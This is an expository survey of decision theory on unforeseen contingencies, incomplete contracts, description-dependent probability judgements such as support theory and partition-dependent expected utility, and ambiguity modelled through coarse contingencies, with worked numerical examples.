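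Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* uses later choices as further evidence, comparing an agent's ranking of menus with what the agent then picks from them. If a diner would pay nothing to add pasta to a menu but sometimes orders it when it is offered, she overlooked a state in which she would want it. The theory characterizes such oversights. It also characterizes agents who anticipate their later choices correctly, and can identify the probabilities they assign to states. It is best at finding contingencies that the agent did not even suspect, whereas Kreps's agent suspects them and pays for flexibility.

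The comparison could sometimes also reveal that an agent has not finished a calculation. An agent that faces the same digit repeatedly will always take the box once it has done the calculation, so it will never take the $190 that it paid to keep available. But if the rule names a different digit each time, about one box in ten should be empty, and the agent's choices will resemble those of someone whose tastes change.

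In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) addresses the missing probabilities by letting choices among menus depend on information. He aims to separate the tastes an agent may have from how likely the agent thinks each one is. Those probabilities would still not show whether the agent is uncertain about its tastes, about events or about the result of a calculation.

Unforeseen contingencies are also hard to separate from *ambiguity*, where the agent can list the possibilities but does not know their probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described plausible choices that no subjective probabilities could explain, and a theory of ambiguity had to account for them. Dekel and colleagues wrote in 1998 that nobody had found a comparable example for unforeseen contingencies. An agent uneasy about unforeseen contingencies might value each menu by the worst state, using the formula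 min max U(*b*, *s*), but a cautious agent who foresees everything could do the same. Other economists treat some hedging under ambiguity as a sign that the agent's contingencies are coarse.

*A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov 2018) defines unforeseen contingencies through an agent's choices over time. The agent knows that it cannot foresee everything, so unforeseen events affect its choices even though it cannot plan for them individually. Many theories of choice over time are *recursive*, meaning that the agent values a plan by working backwards from the values it will assign later, and *consequentialist*, meaning that later choices depend only on what can still happen. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov 2010), proves that every model with both properties implies perfect foresight. Recursive theories of ambiguity therefore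 cannot reproduce the behaviour of Kochov's agent, whose set of foreseen events may grow as it learns.

This test is better than a preference for larger menus because it does not count ordinary doubt about probabilities as a lack of foresight. It would also correctly classify the agent with the box as having perfect foresight in Kochov's sense, since that agent can plan for both values of the digit and work backwards from $200 and $190 even though its calculation is unfinished. The concertgoer can do the same for her two moods. The test therefore distinguishes unforeseen contingencies from the other two explanations, but it does not distinguish those two from each other.

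### Do unforeseen contingencies make contracts incomplete?

Most contracts leave out many things that could happen. Economists have often attributed these gaps to the cost of foreseeing and describing such events, and have used this to explain why contracts assign ownership or authority instead of specifying what each party must do. Kreps's model seems to support this explanation, since the parties can write terms for the states they foresee but not for the subjective states within them.

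Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, reply that people who can forecast their payoffs do not need to foresee the events behind them, because they can write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details later. Suppose a laboratory will need an instrument next year that nobody can yet describe. The right one will be worth $1,000 to the laboratory and any other nothing. The contract can let the seller name an instrument next year, which the laboratory can either accept for $1,000 or reject and pay nothing. The seller then has a reason to supply the right instrument, and a payment made today can divide the expected gains.

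If the values are also uncertain, the contract has to make the parties report them truthfully. Maskin and Tirole let one party announce the feasible actions and what each is worth to both sides, and let the other party challenge the announcement. Suppose the laboratory claims that an instrument is worth $700 to it when it is really worth $1,000. The seller can challenge the claim by offering the laboratory a choice between the instrument and $710 in cash. The laboratory pays a large fine for being challenged whichever it picks, so it picks the instrument, which reveals the lie. If the instrument were really worth $700, the laboratory would take the cash, and the seller would owe a fine twice as large. When both parties understand the rules, one proposes an efficient action and the other accepts.

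Their theorem shows that, without renegotiation, the parties can do as well as if they could describe every contingency. It requires *welfare-neutrality*: the best contract must give the parties the same utilities in any two situations that differ only in details irrelevant to their preferences. Maskin and Tirole give an example where this fails. A worker makes a widget that turns out blue if he works and red if he shirks, although nobody cares about the colour. Because colour is evidence of effort, a contract that mentions it can pay him for blue widgets and spare him all risk. If nobody foresaw the colours, his pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which is partly a matter of luck. According to Maskin and Tirole, however, virtually all models in the incomplete-contracts literature satisfy their conditions.

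Renegotiation is a more serious difficulty. The laboratory and the seller would rather split a fine than pay it to an outsider, and if they expect to do so, the threat of a fine no longer keeps them honest. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. In models of this kind, the parties cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate, and they may do as well without a contract as with the best one available. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties could register their contract publicly, or promise a reward to whichever of them reveals a second, secret contract. They also show that if both parties dislike risk even slightly and fines can be large, the contract can impose a random fine that hurts the one who pays without benefiting the one who receives it, which removes the incentive to make a valid challenge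 fail. Tirole, in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Maskin, in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), continued to question the theory's foundations but did not deny that its account of ownership is useful.

Another reply gives "unforeseen" a different meaning. In *Unforeseen contingencies*, Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli model contingencies whose consequences and probabilities the parties know, but which no finite description captures without leaving out something important. Two people who want to insure each other may then be unable to write down the best agreement. Unlike Kreps's agent, they understand what could happen and lack only a way to describe it fully.

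Whether the argument applies to Kreps's agent depends on whether she really foresees her payoffs. Dekel and colleagues accept that the physical events are irrelevant if everyone knows the possible payoffs. But if the subjective states only summarize the choices of someone who cannot imagine the future, she has no list of payoffs to put in a contract and cannot use Maskin and Tirole's scheme. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues doubted that people who face unforeseen contingencies would forecast their payoffs correctly, though they also doubted that dropping the assumption of correct forecasts would lead to interesting results.

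Limited reasoning may be the better explanation. Maskin and Tirole's parties need to propose only one action, but each must understand the announcements, challenges and fines that would follow a false proposal. The worker in Lipman's example, who distrusts complicated terms, is unlikely to understand these even if she has foreseen everything that could happen.

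## Probabilities that depend on how events are described

Telling an investor that there might or might not be a revolution in Haiti rules nothing out, but it can change the investor's decision if they had not thought of a revolution. Psychologists have similarly found that people often judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. One explanation is that people assign probabilities to descriptions rather than to events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities even for someone who would immediately agree that they mean the same thing.

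### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed this idea into a theory of how people judge probability. They call a description of an event a *hypothesis*. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" are two hypotheses about the same event. Each hypothesis *A* has a number *s*(*A*), its *support*, which measures the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. If *A* and *B* exclude each other, the judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

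P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

Support may reflect how easily examples come to mind, or how well a case fits a stereotype. Suppose "an accident" has a support of 3 and "any other cause" has a support of 7. A person then gives an accident a probability of 30%. If listing kinds of accident raises the support for an accident to 5, its probability rises to 5/12, or about 42%. Listing the other causes instead would lower the probability below 30%.

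Tversky and Koehler call this listing *unpacking*. It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or draw attention to ones they already had in mind. In their cause-of-death study, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "natural causes". Karmarkar (2022) cites similar findings about financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts.

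Doctors do the same with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half divided a probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The figures for ectopic pregnancy below were calculated by subtraction.

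| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" covers the same diseases in both columns. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, but they gave it too little weight when the list did not name it.

Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a patient who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death after discharge but within a year, survival for one to ten years, and survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. Forgetting cannot explain this result, because any physician knows that the other outcomes are possible. The physicians seem to have given too much weight to whichever outcome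 the question mentioned.

Unpacking also affected decisions in one study. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the case notes said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", 20% chose to order the scan. When the notes also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

The students may have taken the longer list as a hint from whoever wrote the notes. Redelmeier and colleagues reply to this objection for probability judgements, pointing out, for example, that the heart attack experts knew other physicians were judging different outcomes. That reply does not cover the scan, where a sensible student might well wonder why the notes mentioned bleeding around the brain.

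### Two hypotheses, or more than two

The formula implies that the probabilities of two hypotheses that together cover every possibility add up to one, because each appears in the other's denominator. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this on 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This counts against the simpler explanation that people exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about, since the averages would then add up to more than 100%.

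Other psychologists doubt that the result shows much about how people weigh evidence. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that a scale from 0 to 100 prompts people to think about the alternative, because they have to divide the scale between the two hypotheses. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its alternative can sum to more or less than one. They revised the formula to allow that people may treat a hypothesis differently when it is the one being judged than when it is the alternative.

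Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised another part of the theory in 1997. In the original version, the support of a hypothesis that lists its parts was the sum of the supports of those parts. In the revised version, it may be less than the sum:

*s*(natural causes) ≤ *s*(heart disease, cancer or another natural cause) ≤ *s*(heart disease) + *s*(cancer) + *s*(another natural cause)

The first inequality comes from listing the parts, and the second comes from judging each part separately. A person may therefore give the list a higher probability than "natural causes" and give the three causes an even higher total when judging them one at a time.

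### From judgements to choices

Support theory predicts the probabilities people report but not the choices they make. The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin extended it to choice in a 2010 paper. An earlier version, *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin 2007), begins with an insurance contract that sets one charge for surgery. A second contract lists "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and "other surgeries" separately, with that same charge for each. The two contracts provide the same cover, but a consumer who had not thought of laminotomies might pay more for the second.

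In their theory, a description is a partition of the states, such as {surgery, no surgery}. Every event *E* has a weight ν(*E*), which need not be additive, so the weight of "surgery" can differ from the sum of the weights of "laminotomy" and "other surgeries". To get probabilities, the agent divides each weight by the total for the partition in use, which Ahn and Ergin call π:

μ<sub>π</sub>(*E*) = ν(*E*) ÷ Σ ν(*F*), where the sum runs over all events *F* in π

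The agent then assigns the value Σ μ<sub>π</sub>(*E*ᵢ) · *u*(*x*ᵢ) to an act that yields *x*₁ in *E*₁, *x*₂ in *E*₂ and so on. They call this *partition-dependent expected utility*. With any one partition, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer whose probabilities add up to one. If the weights are additive, the partition makes no difference and the theory reduces to standard expected utility.

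Suppose a consumer who is indifferent to risk can choose between $1,200 in cash and a policy that pays $10,000 if she needs surgery. She assigns a weight of 10 to surgery, 90 to no surgery, 5 to a laminotomy and 10 to other surgeries.

| How the policy describes the payment | Probability of surgery | Value of the policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for surgery | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | $1,000 | Cash |
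| $10,000 for a laminotomy, $10,000 for other surgeries | 15 ÷ 105 = 14.3% | $1,429 | Policy |

Splitting "surgery" into "laminotomies" and "other surgeries" reverses her choice, although it changes no payment. She gives "surgery" the same weight as "other surgeries", so she gives laminotomies no weight until the policy mentions them.

Ahn and Ergin assume that an agent comparing two options uses every distinction that either description makes. A new employee choosing between a health plan that lists maternity care and one that lists family planning has both in mind. The consumer would therefore be indifferent between the two versions of the policy if she saw them side by side, because she would be thinking of laminotomies when she evaluated each one.

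### How the descriptions are linked

The usual axioms for expected utility apply to each description separately. If the agent's probabilities under one description had no connection with those under another, the theory would predict very little. Two additional axioms make a single set of weights fit all descriptions.

The first is Savage's sure-thing principle. In this setting, it also means that if two acts differ only when the consumer needs surgery, her choice between them should not depend on how finely the acts describe the other cases. For example, her choice between two levels of cover for surgery should not depend on whether the plans cover pregnancy in one line or five. This axiom is enough if the descriptions only become finer, as they would for someone who cannot forget a possibility once it has been mentioned.

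An observer may instead be able to use any description in any order, for example by giving different descriptions to different people. Ahn and Ergin then need a second axiom, *binary bet acyclicity*, which concerns chains of simple bets on events. In these chains, no event can occur together with the next one, and the last cannot occur together with the first. If the agent strictly prefers each bet to the next, she must find the first at least as good as the last.

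Ahn and Ergin give an example that satisfies the sure-thing principle but has no consistent weights. There are four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The agent gives every event in a partition equal probability, unless the partition consists of {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, in which case she gives {*a*, *b*} a probability of two thirds. She then prefers $103 on {*c*, *d*} to $102 on *b*, $102 on *b* to $101 on *c*, and $101 on *c* to $100 on {*a*, *b*}. But she also prefers $100 on {*a*, *b*} to $103 on {*c*, *d*}, because $100 × 2/3 is more than $103 × 1/3. Ahn and Ergin's *Supplement to "Framing Contingencies"* (2009) shows that, given some background conditions, the second axiom amounts to requiring that the agent's relative weights do not depend on which sequence of descriptions an observer uses to measure them.

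Banning all cycles would go too far, because it would rule out framing effects. Suppose another policy pays $9,990 for a laminotomy and $10,000 for other surgeries. The consumer values it at about $1,428, so she prefers it to the $1,200. She prefers the $1,200 to the original policy, described simply as $10,000 for surgery. Yet she prefers the original policy to the new one, since the original pays $10 more for a laminotomy. The second axiom allows this cycle because the new policy is not a simple bet. A trader could profit from the cycle only if the consumer kept forgetting about laminotomies.

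*Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (Kopylov 2015) considers agents whose beliefs depend on descriptions in other ways. If the consumer valued each policy using only its own description, she would value the new policy at $1,428 and the original at $1,000, although the original never pays less than the new one. If she instead used the distinctions drawn in the descriptions of all the available options, she would switch from the cash to the original when the new policy was added to the choice between them. In either case, she would violate a standard axiom of rational choice.

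If the agent gives some weight to every event that a description mentions, her choices determine all the weights up to a common multiplier, except the weight of the set of all states. An observer can therefore learn more about her beliefs than about those of Lipman's agent, whose choices fit many different probabilities. But the modeller must supply the states and know which description the agent used. Safonov (2023), in *Framing and Ambiguity*, studies the case where the framing is unobservable. A consumer who turns down the policy may then have overlooked laminotomies or may think that surgery is unlikely.

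### Does the evidence fit a single set of weights?

If one set of weights fits every description, describing some possibilities more finely should not change the relative probability of the others. Ahn and Ergin cite a 1999 experiment by Craig Fox, in which people judged the chances of professional basketball teams. The ratios of their judgements fitted this prediction very well. The Stanford doctors' judgements fitted it less well. Their average probability for gastroenteritis was about 1.6 times that for ectopic pregnancy with the short list, but only about 1.1 times with the long one. These averages come from two groups of doctors, so they do not prove that any one doctor violated the prediction.

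In Ahn and Ergin's theory, a finer description can make an event seem either more or less likely. Tversky and Koehler expected it to make the event seem more likely, which corresponds to *subadditive* weights, where a whole weighs no more than its parts together. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found exceptions in which mentioning unlikely or atypical cases lowered an event's judged probability. For example, a car owner who knows little about engines may pay less for a warranty once it lists the components, because she had imagined more things that could break than the list includes.

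Under the formula, part of an event can even have more weight than the whole. Tversky and Kahneman found that people expect more seven-letter words to end in "ing" than to have "n" as their sixth letter, although all the words ending in "ing" have that "n". Ahn and Ergin apply the same idea to the Linda problem, where "feminist bank teller" may have more weight than "bank teller". But this explanation works only if people judge the two descriptions separately. In the model, someone who considers both at once divides bank tellers into feminists and others and adds the two weights, and so cannot judge a feminist bank teller more likely than a bank teller. Yet the subjects who ranked both descriptions in the original experiment did judge the feminist bank teller more likely.

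### The pull towards equal probabilities

Another explanation of these effects is that people start by dividing probability equally among the cases listed and then adjust too little for what they know. In a 2003 experiment that Ahn and Ergin report, Fox and Rottenstreich asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. The answers depended on whether the wording led people to think of two cases (Sunday or some other day) or seven. Equal division gives Sunday a probability of one half when there are two cases and one seventh when there are seven. As with the heart attack patient, the difference did not arise because people had forgotten some of the possibilities.

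Some of the doctors' answers are also close to an equal split among the entries. Gastroenteritis was one of three entries on the short list and one of six on the long list, and its average probability fell from 31% to 16%. But the doctors gave "none of the above" half of the probability on the short list, well over a third, so they made some allowance for how much that entry covered.

Equal division is an old rule, known as the *principle of insufficient reason*, but it gives different answers when the cases are listed differently. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert thought that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3. He counted three cases: a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no head at all. The first case includes two of the four equally likely sequences, so the correct answer is 3/4. Treating zero, one and two heads as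 equally likely also gives 2/3, which is wrong because two of the four sequences contain exactly one head.

In Ahn and Ergin's theory, d'Alembert is an agent who gives every event the same weight. They also describe a milder version, which mixes ordinary probabilities μ with equal weights:

ν(*E*) = α · μ(*E*) + (1 − α), with α between 0 and 1

When α is 1, the description makes no difference, and when α is 0, only the number of cases matters. To apply the formula to the agent choosing between the box and a sum of cash, suppose μ gives each possible digit of √2 one chance in ten and α is one half. If the rule on the blackboard mentions two cases, "the digit is 1" and "the digit is not 1", their weights are 0.55 and 0.95. The agent then thinks the box holds $200 with probability 0.95 ÷ 1.5, or about 63%, and values it at about $127. If the rule instead lists all ten digits separately, with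 $200 in the box for each one except 1, every digit has the same weight and the agent values the box at $180. An agent offered $150 would therefore take the cash under the two-case rule and the box under the ten-case rule.

The way events are described seems to affect people's probability estimates more when they know less about the subject. Ahn and Ergin cite a 2005 study by Fox and Robert Clemen, who asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. The students' estimates for Harvard law graduates depended heavily on how finely the salary ranges were divided, but their estimates for graduates of their own course depended on this much less. Questions about the Jakarta stock exchange also produced large effects. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues found in *Partition-Dependent Framing Effects in Lab and Field Prediction Markets* that these biases also occur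 in markets where informed traders bet money.

### Which events had the agent overlooked?

Dekel and colleagues suggested testing for unforeseen contingencies with uninformative remarks like the one about Haiti, and Ahn and Ergin's theory offers a way to do this. Ahn and Ergin call an event *transparent* if mentioning it never changes the agent's choices, whatever else the description contains. At the other extreme, a *completely overlooked* event has no effect on the agent's choices until somebody mentions it. For the consumer, laminotomies are such an event. If every event is completely overlooked and there are at least three states, an agent who never gives part of an event more weight than the whole must assign equal probability to each case listed.

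Testing one description is not enough to tell whether an agent already had an event in mind. Suppose there are four states, and the agent gives equal weight to each event in a description. If she starts with {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, each has a probability of one half. Mentioning {*b*, *c*} splits both events, so their probabilities do not change, and it looks as if she had {*b*, *c*} in mind all along. But if she starts with {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*, *d*}, then {*a*, *b*} is twice as likely as {*c*, *d*}. Mentioning {*b*, *c*} now splits only {*c*, *d*}, which makes {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} equally likely.

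Even a complete test cannot show why someone overlooked an event. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, mechanics judged why a car would not start, and their answers depended on whether the list of possible causes named the components of each part. The mechanics had certainly heard of those components, but someone who had never heard of laminotomies could respond to a list in the same way.

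### What this has to do with logic

Tversky and Koehler thought that descriptions of the same event ought to have the same probability. They called this principle "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", because nobody can think of every relevant possibility. This inability is a kind of failure of logical omniscience. The consumer knows what "surgery" means, and it follows that laminotomies are covered, but she does not draw this conclusion when she values the policy.

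However, the consumer has not missed a deduction. If someone points out that a laminotomy is an operation, she will agree at once, and people who are asked about the hottest day know which days "some other day" includes. By contrast, when the patient in Blume and colleagues' theory does not connect survival rates with death rates, an explanation rules out states that he thought possible. Explaining the insurance policy to the consumer rules out nothing and only gives her a longer list to think about. She may go back to the shorter list the next time she sees a policy.

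Ahn and Ergin attach weights to events, so changing the words without changing the partition has no effect. "The number is even" and "its square is even" therefore have the same weight, even for someone who cannot prove them equivalent, unless the modeller adds an impossible state, as Lipman does. Representing doubt about the digit of √2 also requires an impossible state. With such states, the theory can explain why the wording of the rule changes the value of the box, but the weights contain no information about what the agent could calculate or how long it would take.

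## Ambiguity as a result of coarse contingencies

The consumer who overlooked laminotomies did not suspect that her idea of surgery was incomplete. An agent that does suspect it has overlooked something may become cautious, and some economists use this caution to explain a well-known puzzle about betting. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected utility with purely subjective non-additive probabilities*, describes a version with two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour to bet on, then draws a ball from that urn. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. If their choices revealed probabilities, black and red from urn B would each have a probability below one half, although the two probabilities must sum to one.

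Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*. One explanation is that the person thinks in *coarse contingencies*, possibilities she can describe but that do not determine what each option yields. For someone holding a ticket on black, "a ball comes out of urn B" is a coarse contingency because it does not specify the ball's color.

### Belief functions and the Choquet integral

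Suppose an investor wants to know whether a share will rise (*a*) or fall (*b*) after the central bank's next decision.

| Interest rates | Probability | What the investor thinks will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.4 | *a* |
| Raised | 0.2 | *b* |
| Unchanged | 0.4 | *a* or *b* |

If she is cautious, she assumes that unchanged rates will lead to whichever outcome is worse for her. A ticket that pays $100 on a rise is worth $40 to her, and one that pays $100 on a fall is worth $20. Together the tickets pay $100 whatever happens, so she values the pair at $100, although their separate values add up to $60.

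Let *m*(*C*) be the probability of the contingency that leaves open exactly the outcomes in the set *C*. The investor's confidence in an event *E* is the total probability of the contingencies that guarantee it:

ν(*E*) = Σ *m*(*C*), where the sum runs over all sets *C* contained in *E*

So ν(*a*) = 0.4, ν(*b*) = 0.2 and ν(*a* or *b*) = 1. A capacity built this way is a *belief function*, an idea from work by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer in the 1960s and 1970s. The weights a belief function gives to the separate parts of an event never add up to more than the weight it gives to the whole, so it cannot describe the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates, which added up to 164%.

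The cautious agent values an act *f* by taking the worst utility in each contingency and averaging:

V(*f*) = Σ *m*(*C*) · min *u*(*f*(*s*)), where the minimum is over the outcomes *s* in *C*

The *Choquet integral* gives the same number using only the capacity. If the utilities that the act can yield are *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *x*ₙ, then

V(*f*) = *x*₁ + Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁) · ν(*f* yields at least *x*ᵢ), where *i* runs from 2 to *n*

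Piermont's game-show contestant values her tickets by this method. If an act pays the investor $100 for a rise and $40 for a fall, the average of the worst cases is 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 40 = $64. The Choquet integral gives the same value, 40 + 0.4 × 60 = $64, because she is sure of $40 and the rise that would bring another $60 has a capacity of 0.4. Schmeidler (1986) shows in *Integral representation without additivity* that a continuous rule for valuing acts takes this form exactly when the value of two acts together equals the sum of their separate values, for every pair of acts that never move in opposite directions. The investor's two tickets do move in opposite directions, so each offsets the other's losses.

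Her beliefs do not expose her to a Dutch book. When she sells a ticket on a rise, a rise is the worse outcome for her if rates are unchanged, so she asks at least $80. She asks at least $60 for a ticket on a fall. A bookmaker who buys both from her pays at least $140 for a certain $100. One who sells her both receives at most $60 and has to pay out $100, whereas the man with the 60-cent rain tickets would pay too much for his.

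### How much caution?

Mukerji (1996), in *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model*, separates two parts of this explanation. If an agent knows that its perception of future contingencies is incomplete, its beliefs will be nonadditive. If it also acts with a certain kind of caution, its choices may follow the Choquet integral. Mukerji defends both as "procedural rationality", meaning they are a reasonable way for an agent with an incomplete picture to decide.

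Caution has to be a separate assumption because a coarse contingency does not by itself fix a price. Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, models an agent who knows that her perception of the states is too coarse. As Dekel and colleagues explain in their survey, an act in this theory assigns a set of possible consequences to each coarse state, where Savage's acts assign a single one. The agent values each set at

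α × (utility of the worst consequence) + (1 − α) × (utility of the best)

The weight α, which may differ from one set to another, measures pessimism. It makes a large difference to the investor.

| Pessimism α | Ticket on a rise | Ticket on a fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| 1/2 | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 0 | $80 | $60 | $140 |

When α is one half, she prices the two bets as someone with ordinary probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would. An observer who saw only these two bets would not notice that she has no idea what effect unchanged rates will have.

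The formula also applies to the man who thinks about rain but not about a revolution in Haiti. Whatever the weather, he sees that an investment there could gain 10 or lose 100, so he values it at 10 − 110α. An umbrella is worth 5 or 6, depending on the weather, so he prefers the investment only if α is below about 4%. Ghirardato's agent knows that his contingencies are too coarse. Dekel and colleagues contrast this with a theory by Salvatore Modica, Aldo Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon, in which the agent considers the same contingencies without knowing that they are too coarse, and implicitly takes some default for granted. If his default is that there will be no revolution, he values the investment at 10 and makes it.

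Ghirardato keeps the sure-thing principle, although the usual theories of nonadditive probability weaken it. He applies it to acts as the agent perceives them. If two acts have the same set of possible consequences when it rains, the agent chooses between them by what they could yield when it is dry. The nonadditivity arises because the agent puts probabilities on sets of consequences, and these do not translate into additive probabilities for the individual consequences.

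The theory also describes what happens when the agent comes to understand more. Suppose the investor realizes that, if rates stay the same, the share will rise when exports grow and fall when they shrink, and she gives these two cases probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Her tickets are now worth $70 and $30, which add up to $100. Ghirardato argues that if the agent's perception is faithful to reality and becomes finer and finer, she will resemble Savage's agent in the limit.

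The weak point, according to Dekel and colleagues, is that the modeller has to supply the sets of consequences. An outsider could in principle list Savage's states and consequences, but the set {−100, 10} is the agent's own view of the investment. Unless choices reveal that set, it is unclear whether the theory has any testable implications. They acknowledge that Savage also assumes that people perceive their options as the acts he writes down.

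### A taste for late coin tosses

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, derive the agent's coarse contingencies from preferences, whereas Mukerji and Ghirardato take the agent's coarse perception as given. Like Dekel and colleagues, they begin only with a ranking of menus of lotteries. They identify a preference for randomizing as the behaviour that would reveal coarse perception.

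Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two tickets the investor holds. If the coin lands today, she will hold a ticket worth $40 or one worth $20, an average of $30. If it lands after the share price has moved, she has an even chance of $100 whether the share rises or falls, so the arrangement is worth $50. Epstein and colleagues compare her to someone playing against a malevolent nature that fills in the missing details to her disadvantage. Once she has a particular ticket, nature can make it lose, but it cannot make both tickets lose. The standard defence of the independence axiom for menus assumes that she does not care when the coin lands, so her preference for the late toss counts against that defence.

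What she will pay for a menu depends on what she expects to know when she chooses from it. If she expects to know the complete state by then, she values a menu *x* at

W(*x*) = min Σ π(*u*) · max *u*(*b*)

Here *u* is a possible future utility function, *b* is an option on the menu, and the minimum is over a set of probability measures π. She is uncertain today only about how likely each *u* is. If she expects to know no more than which coarse contingency has occurred, each contingency is a set *U* of utility functions, and she values the menu at

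W(*x*) = Σ μ(*U*) · max min *u*(*b*)

She picks the option whose worst case in *U* is best. For the investor, the set in the first formula contains every measure that gives a rise a probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Menu | Expects to know everything | Expects to know only the rate decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a rise | $40 | $40 |
| Ticket on a fall | $20 | $20 |
| Either ticket | $100 | $60 |
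| Either ticket, or a late coin toss between them | $100 | $80 |

An observer can distinguish the two cases by offering to add the coin toss to the menu. The investor who expects to remain uninformed will pay $20 for it, and the other will pay nothing.

Epstein and colleagues prove that each formula is equivalent to a list of axioms. For an agent who expects coarseness to persist, choices also determine the weights μ uniquely, once the theorist fixes a utility scale. For these results, they have the agent rank lotteries over menus too. They also assume that she is certain which option will turn out worst and, in the theory of persistent coarseness, which will turn out best. They admit that this is "excess baggage", and such certainty is odd in an agent who cannot say what might happen.

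In all three theories, the agent knows that its contingencies are coarse. *Ambiguity and awareness* considers an agent that does not know what it is missing. Suppose the chance of a rise is 30% if two firms are planning to merge and 70% if they are not, and the investor has never thought of a merger. She cannot assign a probability to a merger, so she cannot average the two figures, but she may entertain every probability of a rise from 30% to 70%. She is as hesitant as Ghirardato's agent but could not explain why.

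The preference for late coin tosses is the kind of example that Dekel and colleagues had asked for, because it is a sensible response to coarse contingencies and their axioms rule it out. But it does not show that the agent has failed to foresee anything. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for persistent coarseness also fits an agent who can describe every complete state and merely expects vague news about which one is true. For example, the bettor at urn B can list both colours, and she might also prefer a late coin toss.

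### Coarse states for an agent who makes no logical mistakes

Lipman gives the most direct reason not to read nonadditive beliefs as a sign of faulty reasoning. His impossible states are useful even when the agent recognizes every logical equivalence. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a ticket that wins on red to one that wins on black, but prefer a ticket that wins on black or yellow to one that wins on red or yellow. The second choice differs from the first only in that both tickets also win on yellow, which should make no difference under the sure-thing principle.

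The table adds one coarser state to the three possible ones. In the added state, "the ball is black or yellow" is true but neither colour is specified. The tickets pay $90.

| State | Probability | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/9 | $90 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Black | 1/9 | $0 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| Yellow | 1/9 | $0 | $0 | $90 | $90 |
| Black or yellow, unspecified | 4/9 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90 |
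| **Expected value** | | **$30** | **$10** | **$40** | **$60** |

On these four states, the person is an ordinary expected utility maximizer with additive probabilities, and both of her choices come out right.

The added state consists of the sentences that the black state and the yellow state have in common. Lipman's Theorem 5 shows that such an agent needs only additions of this kind. The theorem assumes that the language contains no contradictions and that, for any group of possible states, it has a sentence that is true in exactly those states. The agent then recognizes every equivalence if and only if each state in its extended set, except possibly one in which every sentence is true, consists of the sentences that one or more possible states have in common. Lipman combines this with his expected utility theorem, which does not assume the sure-thing principle, to show that the extra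 states can "rectify" failures of that principle for an agent whose logic is perfect.

Lipman presents this as a generalization of a result in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral* (1992, published 1994). They turn a capacity on states into an additive measure on a larger space, whose points are events. For a belief function, the Choquet integral is then an average of worst cases, as it was for the investor. In their construction, an act's payment in "black or yellow, unspecified" must be the lower of its payments in the black and yellow states. Lipman leaves the payment open, so his version also covers people who enjoy ambiguity. However, it also covers someone who prefers a ticket on black to a ticket on "black or yellow". Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is more informative because it excludes that preference.

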